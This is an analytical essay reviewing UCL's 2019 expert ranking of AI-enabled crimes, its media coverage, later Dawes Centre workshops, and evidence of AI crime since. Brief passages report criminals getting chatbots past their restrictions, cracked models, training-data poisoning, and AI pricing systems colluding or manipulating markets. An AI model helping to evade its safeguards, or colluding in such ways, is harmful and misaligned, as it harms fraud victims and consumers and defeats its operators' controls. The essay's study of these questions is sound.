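"AI-enabled future crime" presented its ranking as tentative, but most people who heard of the study probably read a more confident account. University College London announced in its press release that experts had ranked fake audio and video as the most worrying use of AI for crime or terrorism. The release listed the four criteria and the sectors the delegates came from, but did not mention that the results were speculative or that current events had influenced them.

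Phys.org, a science news site, republished the press release, and Help Net Security's *Ways AI could be used to facilitate crime* repeated parts of it almost word for word. Readers who saw the claim on several websites could have mistaken it for a widely shared finding, even though it came from one press office.

ZDNet's *Evil AI* turned a list of plausible crimes into a forecast with its headline, "the 20 most dangerous crimes that artificial intelligence will create". ZDNet also told readers that AI-written phishing messages would be impossible to distinguish from reality, whereas the paper's prediction was only that they would "appear more genuine". Its "complete ranking" has 19 crimes and omits bias exploitation. To its credit, ZDNet called deepfakes the most serious threat relative to other uses of AI, and the scores can support only relative claims.

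UCL also published a policy briefing alongside the paper. Greatrix, who wrote the Police Foundation post, worked at UCL's Policy Impact Unit, so the university was promoting its own research on another organisation's website. The post is therefore not evidence that the policing think tank had taken up the ranking. Greatrix was more careful than the press office, keeping the warning about speculation and noting that attacks on AI-controlled systems may be very difficult to carry out.

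### Citations in criminology

Criminologists have cited the paper without necessarily using its ratings. In *A Criminology of Machines*, Gian Maria Campedelli cites it in passing and says the work he cites on criminal uses of AI focuses on reinforcement learning (AI that learns by trial and error) rather than generative AI. That describes the paper poorly, because the threat it ranks highest, deepfakes, is a use of generative AI.

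Mingxi Tong cites the UCL paper several times in *The New Actor*, but loosely. In one place, Tong uses it to support the idea that AI systems could become autonomous agents that commit crimes through their own decisions. The UCL authors treated AI as a tool, a target or a context for crime, and none of their 20 threats has an AI system as the offender. Tong also names the paper as one of three sources for a catalogue of AI-assisted crimes that includes sex crimes and digital piracy, neither of which was on the workshop's list.

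*Artificial intelligence and crime* (Hayward and Maas, 2021), an introduction for criminologists, is a better source on AI as an offender. It distinguishes crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. The first two correspond to UCL's categories of AI as a tool and AI as a target. UCL's third category, AI as context, has no obvious counterpart, because frauds of that kind may not involve any AI. A Brazilian journal published a Portuguese translation of the paper, *Inteligência artificial e crime*, in 2026.

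Campedelli summarises Hayward and Maas's category of crimes by AI as cases where an AI system acts as an intermediary in unlawful activity and its behaviour is no longer fully determined in advance. The examples include experiments in which AI systems manipulated markets or colluded, and a real case from 2015 in which an AI agent bought illegal goods online. *AI crime* (Maras, 2026), a short survey for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, still described crimes by autonomous AI systems as anticipated. A program that buys illegal goods on someone's instructions is an intermediary but hardly an independent criminal, so the disagreement may be mostly about definitions.

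The four criteria would not have suited such crimes well. Suppose two companies each use an AI system to set prices, and the systems learn to keep prices high without being told to collude. Delegates could have rated the harm to customers but not the criminal profit, because nobody set out to commit a crime. Campedelli would call this behaviour deviant even if no law prohibited it. The workshop's view of crime was broad enough to include legal but harmful conduct, but this behaviour was left off the list because the organisers looked for human offenders.

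### Two later Dawes Centre exercises

Researchers have reused the format of the 2019 workshop more than its ranking. Two later papers from the Dawes Centre rated future crimes on similar criteria. *Cryptocurrencies and future financial crime* (Trozze, Kamps and colleagues, 2022) covered cryptocurrencies, and a paper by Gómez-Quintero and colleagues covered the metaverse, a set of shared virtual worlds that people enter through devices such as virtual-reality headsets.

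| | AI | Cryptocurrency | Metaverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held | February 2019 | June 2019 | September and November 2022 |
| Participants | 31 | 27 | 27, then 31 |
| Who gave the ratings | Six groups, jointly | Individuals | Individuals |
| Crimes rated | 20 | 5 | 30 |
| Scale | Places on a grid | 1 to 7 | 1 to 10 |
| Criteria | Harm, profit, achievability, difficulty of defeat | Harm, profit, feasibility, defeatability | Harm, frequency, achievability, defeatability |
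| High defeatability means | Hard to stop | Easy to stop | Easy to stop |
| Combined score | Smaller of two sums | None | Harm × frequency |

Both later exercises reversed the defeatability scale, presumably because its name could cause confusion, so anyone comparing the three papers has to reverse the original ratings first.

The cryptocurrency workshop brought together banks, technology companies, police, financial intelligence units and academics. On the first day, each group invented a fraud and then received another group's fraud to prevent. On the second day, participants used their phones to rate five types of crime and how certain they were of each rating. The types they considered most profitable and feasible were ransomware, which locks a victim's data until the victim pays, and pump-and-dump schemes, in which traders talk up the price of an asset and then sell it to the people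 they have persuaded.

Participants also thought pump-and-dumps were the least harmful of the five, possibly because they saw few real victims. Some argued that anyone trading cryptocurrencies should know the risk. Trozze and colleagues reported each criterion separately, so readers can see this contrast, which a combined score would have hidden.

The expert ratings also differed from the research literature. Ponzi schemes and similar investment programmes appeared in 44.4% of the academic studies that Trozze and colleagues reviewed, but participants did not consider them especially profitable or feasible. Participants were much more worried about ransomware and wallet scams, which had received only modest attention from researchers. This difference supports the UCL team's decision to hold a workshop as well as read the literature, although it doesn't show that the experts were right.

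The metaverse study changed more of the method. Participants first spent ten minutes silently writing down possible crimes, which gave quieter people a chance to contribute before discussion began. They then rated every crime anonymously and scored their confidence in each rating from 1 to 10. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues weighted the ratings by these confidence scores. For example, if one person rates a crime 9 with a confidence of 8 and another rates it 3 with a confidence of 2, the weighted average is (9 × 8 + 3 × 2) / 10 = 7.8, while the ordinary average is 6. The weighting helps if more confident participants know more about the crimes, but otherwise it makes the results worse.

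The biggest change was replacing criminal profit with frequency, the likely number of offences in a given period. Risk was average harm multiplied by average frequency. In the first group, attacks on physical infrastructure had a higher harm rating than hate crime (8.42 against 7.81). But participants expected hate crime to be far more common (8.58 against 3.41), so its risk score was 67.0, compared with 28.7 for infrastructure attacks.

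Five of the first group's ten highest risks were sexual crimes, with child sexual abuse material and grooming in the top two places. Stalking came ninth out of 30, although the AI delegates had put it second from last. The frequency criterion explains only part of this, since participants also rated the harm of stalking at 7.80 out of 10. The subject and scope matter too, because immersive virtual worlds make crimes against the person an obvious worry, and the study excluded terrorism, which had featured heavily in the AI workshop.

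The second group was almost entirely police officers from 16 countries who were attending an Interpol meeting. Its risk scores correlated strongly with the first group's (0.80). This is better evidence of agreement than the AI workshop could offer, but the second group worked from the first group's list of crimes and heard shortened versions of the same presentations.

The cryptocurrency exercise took place more than a year before "AI-enabled future crime" came out, and Trozze and colleagues do not list the paper in their references, so the exercise was not borrowed from it. The two workshops more likely drew on a common approach at the Dawes Centre. The metaverse study is more closely related to the 2020 paper. Its definition of defeatability is worded almost identically, down to the examples of Google and a biometric scanner for every computer user, but the table of definitions gives no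 source.

### What criminals have done since

Nobody can check the ranking against crime statistics, because suitable ones do not exist. Maras says "we don't really know" how widespread AI crime is. Countries have no standard categories for it and no common way of recording it, so information comes mainly from criminal cases, government press releases and the news. Researchers can use these sources to show that a type of crime happens, but not to compare how much damage different types do, which is what the ranking was about.

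There is good evidence that AI-enabled impersonation happens. Lawal and Jones, in *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, report that criminals in the UK and elsewhere already use deepfake video to obtain fraudulent bank transfers. Tong reports that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) described criminals in 2024 using AI-generated voices to impersonate relatives and public figures, which is very close to the fraud the delegates imagined in 2019. Maras adds a case of property fraud in which an impostor poses as a homeowner to sell the house.

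Maras is more cautious about individual phone scams. In a typical case, a caller tells a grandparent that a grandchild needs money after an accident, an arrest or a kidnapping. Victims say they heard the relative's voice, but that does not prove that AI produced it. Criminals in Mexico had done the same thing with actors, and frightened people are bad at telling the difference over the phone. Counts of deepfake fraud that rely on victims' reports could therefore be too high, but they could also be too low, because victims never recognise the most convincing fakes.

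Phishing has developed much as the delegates expected, perhaps with less technical effort. The FBI found criminals using AI to write messages and create sender profiles and websites. AI translation also removes the grammar and spelling mistakes that used to give away foreign fraudsters. According to Maras, criminals have got ordinary commercial chatbots to help by disabling their restrictions or wording requests carefully. None of these methods requires the automated experiments on victims anticipated in the paper.

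Romance fraud has no separate entry in the 2019 list, but it shows the same advantage of scale. Lawal and Jones describe multilingual chatbots that manage several victims at once. A chatbot can do much of the work of gaining each victim's trust, which takes a human fraudster weeks.

Maras describes criminals using generative AI to manipulate images, audio and video for sextortion. This kind of blackmail relies on faked evidence, not on secrets found in large collections of personal data. The delegates' fairly low achievability rating now looks too low for this form of the crime.

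The delegates' doubts about AI-driven cyber attacks also look mistaken now. Maras reports that criminals use AI to find weaknesses in computer systems and to develop malware that adapts to avoid detection. Some use "dark AI", meaning cracked versions of legitimate models. Security researchers considered these tools limited in 2023, but by 2025 new ones such as Xanthorox were supposedly running on their developers' private servers, which would make them harder to trace and shut down. Such tools fit Caldwell's prediction about outsourcing. Maras also says criminals have poisoned the training data of AI systems, another crime the delegates had thought hard to achieve.

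Of the threats the workshop rated highly, driverless vehicles used as weapons have the least evidence of actual use. Maras describes no such attack, but this is weak evidence because the survey is part of a volume on threats in cyberspace. Tong cites a 2024 warning from the US Department of Homeland Security about the manipulation of self-driving cars and drones, which does not show that an attack has happened. The workshop's 15-year period runs until 2034, so the delegates may still be right. But they rated these attacks as highly achievable, and so far there is much stronger evidence that phishing and impersonation are achievable.

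Forgery's low rating deserves another look, because the delegates had fake art and music in mind when they put it last. The FBI's 2024 list includes AI-generated images of identity documents, which a fraudster can send online without producing a physical card. These images have more in common with deepfakes than with forged paintings, and the workshop's category was too narrow to include them. Maras also reports the use of AI for online harassment, which overlaps with the broad category of AI-assisted stalking. The survey does not mention fake reviews or forged art.

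### The missing sexual crimes

The most serious gap in the 2019 list is sexual crime. The 20 threats do not include making sexual deepfakes or AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The paper comes closest when it remarks that offenders might alter pornographic images to hide them from automated detection, but this concerns evading the police rather than making the images.

Maras treats AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual sexual images as established forms of AI crime. In 2025, Operation Cumberland, an investigation involving 19 countries, led to arrests of people linked to an online platform for AI-generated child abuse material. Non-consensual sexual images mainly target women, and sexual deepfakes are illegal only where the law prohibits this kind of abuse. Maras puts such offences in a separate category, "crimes in the machine", where the content itself is the crime.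 UCL's scheme has no equivalent category. It focused on what criminals might do with a fake, which made it easy to overlook cases where making the fake is already the offence.

The choice of delegates may have contributed, since none came from the voluntary sector. Four people at the first metaverse workshop did, and participants there added child sexual abuse material to the threats that the researchers had found in the literature. This explanation is uncertain, because the National Crime Agency, which also deals with child abuse, sent someone to the AI workshop.

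The delegates' preference for threats that scale does not justify the omission, because any number of people can use the same image-making tool at very little cost. The danger could also have been foreseen in 2019. Gómez-Quintero and colleagues point to a 1995 study in which experts had already predicted computer-generated sexual abuse material.
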